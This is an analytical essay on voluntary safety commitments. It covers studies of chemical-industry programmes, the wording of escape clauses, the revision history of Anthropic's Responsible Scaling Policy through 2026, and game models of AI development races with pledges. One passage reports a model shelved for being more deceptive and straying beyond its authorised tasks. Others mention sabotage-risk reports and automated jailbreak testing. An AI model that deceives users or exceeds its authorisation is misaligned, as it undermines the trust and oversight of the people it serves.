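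Selection can also hide a programme's benefits. If the firms that join have old plants that are hard to clean up, they may improve more slowly than other firms even though the programme is helping them. Harrison describes both errors in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. She expects exaggerated benefits to be the more common error when a programme offers no subsidy, because the firms most likely to join are then those that have already paid for the improvement.

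Often there are no reported results to compare with what firms promised. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring and 47 required no monitoring. American chemical plants are an exception because federal law has required them since 1987 to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they have promised to reduce them.

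#### Responsible Care

Economists have used these reports to study Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989 and made a condition of membership. Public trust in the industry had fallen steadily during the 1980s, especially after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

The association's members had to follow more than 100 management practices but set their own targets for pollution. A firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

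In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount predicted for its size and type. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members of the programme, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector, whereas a programme for environmental leaders would attract firms that polluted less.

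After allowing for size, sector and past pollution, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between members and non-members. They again estimated slower improvement for members, but the result was no longer statistically significant. This second test relied on firms that joined or left the programme, and few did so after 1990. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that members had not improved faster than other firms.

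The industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so evaluators who looked only at members could easily have judged the programme a success. After 1990, however, non-members began to improve faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, it did some good that comparing the two groups would miss.

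*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. It uses instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join the programme but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway, but that pressure does nothing directly to a Dow plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for reasons like this become cleaner than similar plants, the programme probably caused the difference.

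Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, became dirtier relative to equivalent plants whose owners did not, releasing 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years.

The method fails if the lessons Dow learns in New Jersey also help it in Louisiana, although the researchers ran statistical checks for this problem. The figure also makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, covered fewer plants and found that membership made no difference on average to pollution relative to plant size. Only some of its calculations gave an increase, of 7% to 9% for air pollution. All of these results are evidence against the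 claim that the programme reduced pollution, but they are weaker evidence that it made pollution worse.

King and Lenox had already described how membership might do harm. If outsiders can't tell how well a firm is performing, membership makes a careless firm look like a careful one, and activists and regulators may leave it alone. The firm can then spend less on pollution control than it would have to if it weren't a member.

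The same two economists found a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables, and estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, while instrumental variables can give large errors if the assumption behind them is slightly wrong. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

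Members had promised both to run safer plants and to pollute less, under the same programme and with no penalties. The results most likely differed because of who is harmed by failure. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A firm that learns through the programme how to prevent explosions therefore has good reason to use that knowledge even without a penalty.

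Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to its critics, which was that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included outside verification. The pollution and accident studies all end by 2001, so their results apply only to the programme before these changes.

#### The 33/50 programme

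The US government ran its own voluntary scheme at about the same time. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% from 1988 levels by 1992, and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set their own targets, and they could drop out without penalty. In return they got publicity, certificates and a chance to share information.

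The agency reported that the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the goal covered all releases of the chemicals, including those from firms that never joined the programme, and cuts made in the three years before the programme began also counted towards it.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tried to isolate the effect of commitments by comparing 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 participating firms between 1991 and 1995. Some facilities had made their own commitment to the agency, separately from their parent company, and others had not. Releases fell, but a facility's own commitment had no detectable effect on them.

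Every facility in the sample belongs to a firm that joined, so the design avoids selection bias from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. However, if head office responded to the company's promise by ordering cuts at every site, committed and uncommitted facilities would improve together, and the comparison would not detect the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that a facility's own pledge added little, but weaker evidence about the company's pledge.

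Other researchers have reached different conclusions. According to Vidovic and Khanna, Bi and Khanna (2009) found that participating facilities reduced their releases significantly, but their study also included facilities whose parent companies had never joined. Khanna and Damon (1999) reported significant reductions for whole firms. Innes and Sam (2008) note that Vidovic and Khanna had disputed that result in an earlier paper, arguing that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time. Releases were falling across American industry in these years, so a study that doesn't fully account for this will overstate the programme's effect. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe researchers as still divided between those who think such programmes are quite effective and those who think they are useless or worse.

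### Where the evidence agrees and where it does not

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things, so they can both be true. The climate study found that most firms met their targets by counting those that reached a number. The chemical studies found that membership of Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, compared with what firms would probably have done without the programme. Responsible Care would also have looked good by the climate study's simpler standard, because pollution fell across the industry.

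Different kinds of firms also joined different programmes. Firms that set climate targets for 2020 had better environmental records than other firms reporting to CDP, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme attracted firms that were dirtier than their competitors. No standard correction for selection bias will therefore work for every voluntary programme, and for AI even the direction of the bias is unclear. The companies with the most developed safety work may have signed first because signing required little extra work. Some may also have signed because they expected the most scrutiny, as the dirtier chemical firms seem to have done.

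The studies agree more on which promises firms keep. Without penalties, firms mostly keep the ones that are cheap or useful to them. All sixteen AI companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Firms in health care and finance met their climate targets more often than firms in energy and materials, where cutting emissions is harder. Chemical companies prevented accidents that would have damaged their own plants but did not reduce pollution faster than their competitors. The main exceptions are the favourable 33/50 studies, which researchers still dispute.

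King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's programme, which had a government regulator behind it and a better record, although nuclear operators were also fewer and faced less competition. AI developers' security promises have had no regulator behind them for most of their history. A developer has its own reason to protect its model weights from theft, since they are its most valuable property. That should be reason enough to pay for defences against ordinary criminals and competitors, but it may not be enough for defences against a foreign intelligence service, which cost far more and mainly protect people outside the company.

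## How commitments are worded when the firm may be unable to meet them

A firm that fears a promise will be expensive or impossible to keep can word it so that falling short won't count as a breach. AI companies use four main forms of wording, which can sound alike in a press release but leave the firm with very different options if it can't deliver.

### Four forms of wording

Suppose a developer wants to promise that foreign intelligence services won't be able to steal its model weights, which may be more than any company can manage today.

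A developer that unconditionally promises to protect its model weights is in breach if it can't, and changing what it sells won't cure the breach. Companies therefore tend to make unconditional promises about things they already do. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep at least its third level of safeguards, which it has had since May 2025, whatever its competitors do. But it promises only to maintain the rigour of these protections, and warns that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This wording keeps the promise within the company's power, because it controls how hard it works on security but can't control how good attackers become.

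A developer can keep an if-then commitment even if nobody knows how to build the promised protection, because it can stop development before any model reaches the dangerous capability. Stopping might ruin the company. If the developer doesn't stop, it can break the promise or conclude that the model hasn't really reached the capability.

A commitment can also include an escape clause, which lets the developer go ahead without the protection under stated conditions, typically that a rival is doing the same. Going ahead then breaks no promise, but if the conditions aren't met, the developer still faces the choices above. It matters a lot who decides whether the conditions are met, and in AI companies' frameworks the company usually does.

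Finally, the developer can publish a goal, such as reaching a certain level of security by next July, and promise to report whether it got there. Any developer can keep this promise, since one that misses the goal only has to report the miss. Readers learn how the work is going but get no assurance that the weights will be safe.

### Why an escape should cost something

Research on central banks and trade treaties suggests that a promise with an escape clause can be more credible than one without, if using the clause carries a penalty. An escape clause with no penalty weakens the promise.

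Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, considered a government tempted to let inflation rise because this creates jobs for a while. Workers who expect this ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. The government can hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will do too little to protect jobs in a severe crisis. Lohmann let the government overrule the banker at a cost, and showed that the best cost is above zero but not prohibitive, because free overruling would bring back the original inflation problem and a ban on overruling would leave jobs unprotected in a crisis. At the best cost, the banker fights inflation in ordinary times and gives way in a crisis just enough that the government has no reason to step in, so the power to overrule improves policy without ever being used.

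*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies a similar idea to tariffs. Governments that agree to cut tariffs don't know how much pressure they will later face from their own industries. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure will cheat, and the agreement may collapse. A government that foresees this may never sign. With a clause, it can raise a tariff for a time, accept a penalty such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the agreement. Accepting the penalty shows that it still values the agreement. The penalty must be large enough to stop governments from using the clause constantly, but not so large that they never use it.

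The small model used earlier gives the same result with different costs. In this example, keeping a promise costs a firm 10 in nine cases out of ten and 500 in the tenth, and the firm gains 30 by publishing it. If the firm cannot pay to be released from the promise, and the penalty is too high for it ever to break it, the promise costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 59 on average, so the firm doesn't publish. If the firm can pay 50 to be released, it keeps the promise in nine cases out of ten, at an average cost of 9 + 5 = 14, so it publishes. If release costs less than 10, the firm pays for it every time and the promise is worthless. If release costs more than 210, the average cost exceeds 30 and the firm doesn't publish. At any price in between, the firm publishes the promise and keeps it 90% of the time.

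An escape clause works when the firm using it can't avoid a penalty. A trading partner can insist on compensation, but an AI company writes its own escape clause, judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and can rewrite the clause later. The penalty is then mostly embarrassment, which the wording can increase or reduce. A clause can increase it by requiring a disclosure that few executives would want to make. METR, which helped to develop these frameworks, suggested in 2023 that a company using its escape clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its development was no longer safe.

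The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of these conditions, but it would break its commitment if it made the change without disclosing it.

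Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. That condition doesn't require a public announcement or set a minimum standard, so the company would lose much less by using it. It is also hard to say what would count as a breach.

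### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic has used all four forms, and its policy is the best documented case of a company moving from one to another.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause, but with an exception that GovAI found in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Ordinary competition would have fallen far short of that condition.

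The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, made the escape clause much easier to use, because its condition could now be met in a normal year. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Lowering them still carried obligations, including investing significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

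Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance that month and admitted some small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The argument is reasonable and the lapse was trivial, but the company had responded to missing a standard by relaxing it.

These changes left the central promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

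One of Anthropic's thresholds was for a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

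Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, the duty to make an affirmative case, and the language that implied a pause. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its competitors did and those it recommended to the whole industry, and it moved protection against theft by states into the second group. It left its existing safeguards in place. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards were more effective at a similar cost.

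The old policy was also conditional, because of the footnote, but GovAI points out that the default changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the strong safeguards are then only a recommendation, whereas the old wording would have kept them in force.

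Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but did not commit it to doing so. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December.

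Anthropic still makes one promise to delay. If it has built or is about to build a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether such conditions hold. The promise applies when a delay would harm it least, since no rival would be close enough to overtake it.

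### Karnofsky's case for achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had helped METR work out the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, after the company made its early commitments.

Karnofsky's main argument is that the old wording gave people at Anthropic a reason to find that a model had not crossed a capability threshold, or to define the required safeguards so loosely that the company already had them. Employees generally took the wording to mean that Anthropic would need protection against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities, which its leaders thought might well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be the same. He thought this would be bad for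 the company and no help to the world. Reporting that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore trigger consequences that hardly anyone at the company thought sensible.

The weakness of an if-then commitment is that a developer has more reason to deny that the condition has been met when the required response is more severe. Anthropic's record fits this argument fairly well. It applied its stricter safeguards against biological weapons despite ambiguous evidence, but those safeguards were not too burdensome to adopt. When the evidence about automated research was ambiguous, it found that its model had not crossed the threshold. Two cases are weak evidence, and that finding may have been correct.

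Karnofsky concluded that a company should set ambitious but achievable targets. His best example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Making its models robust to jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons took help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic succeeded only because the policy made this robustness a requirement. People disagreed about what the security standard meant. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and the other was ambitious but, in his view, unachievable.

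He also did not want a narrower promise to pause. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can describe them well enough in advance to commit to pausing. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and its rivals would speed up.

### The critics' reply

The critics' strongest point is that people had acted on the promise. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later, and said they had asked him to hold it accountable. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Someone who took a job at Anthropic or argued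 against a stricter law because of that commitment can't get those years back, while the company keeps the staff and goodwill that the promise brought it.

Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, or of decisions that people had based on it. Anthropic's chief executive gives the critics some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this. He doesn't say that the promise to pause was one of those practices, but it was among the company's best-known safety policies, so it very likely attracted some recruits.

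Their other objection is that a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it at will. In terms of the theory above, the power to amend is itself an escape clause, and a firm with two escape clauses will use the easier one. It therefore hardly matters how carefully a company sets the burden of using its official escape clause if it can change the whole document and face only brief bad press. Anthropic never had to show that a rival had crossed a threshold without safeguards, because it removed the promise first. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen.

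Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. A company that wanted people to rely on its promises could delay any weakening by a year, or keep the old terms for models already in training. Readers could then count on the promise for a known period. Karnofsky's objection that nobody can foresee the right circumstances for a pause has less force against a promise that runs for only a year.

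### GovAI's three options

Two GovAI analysts viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options for its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the total risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in its place. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

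The analysts think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, because doing so would damage its reputation less. In their view, a pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a published report admitting to high risk won't have the same effect. They add that other companies may drop similar promises without publishing similar reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. They were less worried than some critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

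Their argument depends on that last belief. If Anthropic was never going to pause, dropping the promise corrected a false impression, but if there was, say, a one in five chance that it would have paused, the company gave up that chance in exchange for better reporting. The list of options also leaves out delay. Anthropic could have published the roadmap and the risk reports in February and kept the promise until it had to decide whether to pause. Karnofsky considered a version of this and didn't think it obviously wrong, but he believed the old requirements were already distorting the company's work.

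### What happened to the published goals

Anthropic set its first roadmap goals in February 2026, and several were due by October. It finished an internal report on data retention in March and had started its unconventional "moonshot" security projects by April. Results on the other goals were more mixed.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on the matching physical security |
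| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution, the document on how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal best shows the value of this form of wording. Its original text, kept in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, says the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic then built an automated system and compared it with the people who had tried to defeat its biological weapons safeguards for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Readers knew in advance both that the company might fail and what would count as success, which was true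 of hardly any earlier safety promise.

Anthropic did worse on its goal concerning Claude's constitution. It admits that it tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Outsiders can't tell whether the check was redundant or too weak to find anything, because the company set the goal, assessed its own progress and then dropped the goal.

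Anthropic also explained that it had postponed the security prototype because it had moved staff to a broader effort to harden its systems, which it thought would do more for safety. It promises to "strive to avoid" making goals easier just because it can't meet them, but a company that is about to miss a goal can nearly always find a better use for its staff and give that as its reason.

Overall, the record supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable goals get done, but it can't show that they are a good substitute for the old promise. A firm that chooses its own goals because they are achievable should meet most of them, and a prototype of a secure environment is much easier to build than a secure company.

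Some evidence also supports Karnofsky's claim about honesty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written jointly with a bot, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's current models had not shown this, so the company based its decision on what it expected from future ones. Under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to more monitoring, security research and outside review, but not to a pause. Karnofsky predicted this kind of admission once the consequences became less severe. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors can face legal action, so the admission may owe more to legal risk than to version 3.0 of the policy.

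### Two companies hold back a model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back a model in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

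On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Journalists described the delay differently. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

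The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, so it shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. He said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the aim was to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay counts against the critics' fear that Anthropic would never slow down once it was free not to, but it doesn't show that the old promise was useless. The promise might have produced a longer or earlier delay, and the critics' complaints about its removal may have helped to produce this one. Criticism from people concerned about AI safety had been mounting when Amodei made the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

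OpenAI's decision is just as hard to interpret. Its published standards may have led managers to shelve a model they would otherwise have sold, which would mean the promise worked. But a model that deceives users and strays from its instructions is also a bad product, and a sensible company would hesitate to sell it even if it had promised nothing.

Neither delay seems to have cost much. OpenAI released a replacement within about two months of the report. Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days before its announcement, and Nolan reports that they rose sharply on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. Karnofsky, however, had been talking about a much longer pause that might last for years.

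Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and has since promised, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This if-then commitment has no escape clause, but it depends on what the company believes. Nobody outside could show that Anthropic had broken it, and the people whose belief would trigger it have more to lose from stopping than almost anyone else. Amodei also wants a law that would block any developer from training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would restore much of what Anthropic gave up in February, but its competitors would have to stop too.

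## A model of a development race in which only firms that pledged are punished

Amodei's proposed law would restrain every developer, whether or not it had promised anything. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a narrower rule, under which developers choose whether to promise to work safely and only those that break their promise are penalised. Unlike the single firm in the small model above, the firm here has a rival, so the time it spends on safety matters as well as the money, because it may lose to a competitor that takes more risks.

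### The race without pledges

Two developers compete for a prize B, such as control of a new market. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost of c and a speed of 1, or unsafely, which avoids the cost and raises its speed to s. The race takes W rounds on average at the safe speed. The faster developer wins the prize, and two equally fast developers split it. They also divide a small income b each round in proportion to their speeds. With probability p_r, a developer that works unsafely suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

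For most of their results, Han and colleagues set B at 10,000, W at 100, b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. A developer's average payoff per round is then:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

When both developers work safely, for example, each gets half of a prize worth 100 per round (50), plus half of the income (2), minus the cost of safety (1), for a total of 51. An unsafe developer finishes sooner, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it.

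The prize is so much larger than the other amounts that leaving them out hardly changes the results. Two safe developers then earn B/2W each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W each. Both are better off if both work safely when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With s at 1.5, that means a risk above about 0.33.

Developers choose separately, though, so they may not reach the result that is best for both. Han and colleagues assume a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more. A developer earning f_A copies one earning f_B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. When β is 1, the value they usually use, a developer copies a rival that earns 5 more about 99% of the time. Developers also occasionally try another strategy at random.

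In a large population, imitation favours whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer earns B/2W against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe work therefore wins out if

B/2W > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W) = (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W,

which simplifies to

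p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, the risk must exceed about 0.78. Restoring the small terms moves the two boundaries only to 0.34 and 0.775.

Between the boundaries, developers would earn more if they all worked safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. At a risk of 0.5, each earns 51 if everyone is safe and 38.5 if nobody is. But an unsafe developer that races against a safe one earns 76, so others copy it.

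The payoffs also imply that the problem is milder in the upper part of this conflict zone. Above a risk of about 0.67, an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns less than the 51 it would earn by working safely, so once everyone works safely, nobody gains by switching. Developers still drift into unsafe work because a safe developer earns only 0.6 when its rival is unsafe. In that range, a believable promise could help even without a penalty, since each developer mainly needs reassurance that the other will work safely. At lower risks in the zone, a developer that trusts its rival to work safely earns most by working unsafely itself.

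The number of developers and the division of the prize both affect how wide the conflict zone is. Han and colleagues report from their earlier work that when more developers compete, the high-risk zone in which imitation selects safe work disappears. In the model, the winner also takes the whole prize. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, because several advanced AI products may coexist. If each developer could earn its half of the prize whatever its rival did, safe work would earn 50 and unsafe work 75 × (1 − p_r). Both boundaries would then be at 0.33, and there would be no conflict zone. The AI market seems to lie between these two cases, since several developers have large businesses but all fear falling behind.

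### Adding the pledge

Before the race, each developer can now offer to work safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both offer. If a developer joins and then works unsafely, the other developer or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, may cut its speed. A developer that never joined faces no penalty for working unsafely. The table uses plain names for the five strategies that Han and colleagues compare.

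| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | If both have pledged | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely and punishes a partner that cheats | Works unsafely |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Works safely but never punishes | Works unsafely |
| False pledger | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Works unsafely |
| Safe abstainer | No | Does not arise | Works safely |

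When an institution does the punishing, there are no enforcers and the other four strategies remain. Joining may also carry a small fee.

When punishment is effective, open risk-takers dominate at low risk and enforcers dominate at moderate risk. Safe abstainers dominate at high risk, because working safely is more profitable there even without an agreement. Developers therefore take risks where that earns them more and work safely otherwise. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing, and they held when Han and colleagues made β ten times larger or smaller.

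Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this rule with two alternatives. With no penalties, unsafe work occurs throughout the conflict zone. Penalties for all unsafe work reduce it there, but they also suppress it at low risks, where developers would gain from it. Penalties for pledge-breakers alone reduce unsafe work in the conflict zone without affecting it at low risks.

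The payoffs explain the difference. At a risk of 0.1, each developer earns 77 × 0.9, or about 69, if everyone works unsafely, and 51 if everyone works safely. If an institution cuts every unsafe developer's speed by 1, those developers move at only 0.5 and lose to any safe rival. Safe work then takes over, and each developer earns about a quarter less than if everyone had worked unsafely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

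If the penalty applies only to pledge-breakers, a developer can avoid it by declining to pledge. An enforcer that meets an open risk-taker has no agreement to honour, so it works unsafely too, and both earn 77 × (1 − p_r). The enforcer can do better only by meeting another enforcer, in which case both earn 51. Ignoring the joining fee, pledging therefore spreads when 51 exceeds 77 × (1 − p_r), the same condition under which safe work is better for everyone. The pledge lowers the value of p_r above which safe work spreads by imitation from 0.78 to 0.34.

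This works because pledgers refuse to work safely alongside a rival that won't pledge. A developer that promised to be safe whatever its rivals did would lose, throughout the conflict zone, to rivals that openly took risks. Anthropic's current policy is also partly conditional on rivals, since it recommends its strongest safeguards to the whole industry and will adopt them if others do.

### Why false pledgers survive weak punishment

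A false pledger gets its partner to work safely and then overtakes it. Without a penalty, false pledgers have the same advantage over honest ones that unsafe developers had over safe ones in the original race, and the boundary returns to 0.78.

A small penalty changes little, because the winner takes the whole prize. If an institution cuts a cheat's speed by 0.4, the cheat still moves at 1.1 and beats an honest partner moving at 1. A cut of 0.5 makes their speeds equal, and only a larger cut makes the cheat lose. Han and colleagues tried cuts of 0.5 and 1 and found that the smaller cut gave weaker results in the conflict zone.

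When partners do the punishing, the outcome also depends on how much punishing slows them down. Han and colleagues compare two cases in which the false pledger loses 1 unit of speed and falls to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer by 0.3, it moves at 0.7 and still wins. If punishing slows it by a full unit, the enforcer stops and the false pledger wins, so false pledgers survive.

Lenient pledgers make this worse. They earn as much as enforcers while nobody cheats, so their numbers can grow unnoticed, and a false pledger that meets one goes unpunished. Han and colleagues suggest that partners could punish cheats by damaging their public reputation, at little loss to themselves. This may not be enough, because the press hardly noticed when firms missed their climate targets.

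### Incentives for joining and incentives for complying

A stiffer penalty can make developers keep their pledges, but it doesn't give them a reason to pledge. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2022) studies how an institution should divide its money between attracting members and making them comply.

The game is simpler than the race. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Beforehand, each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and they share its fee. A strategy specifies whether to join, what to do if there is an agreement, and what to do if there isn't. Han includes all eight combinations. The institution has a fixed budget per player. It can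 spend part of the budget on rewarding players for joining, and it uses the rest either to reward those that comply or to punish those that don't.

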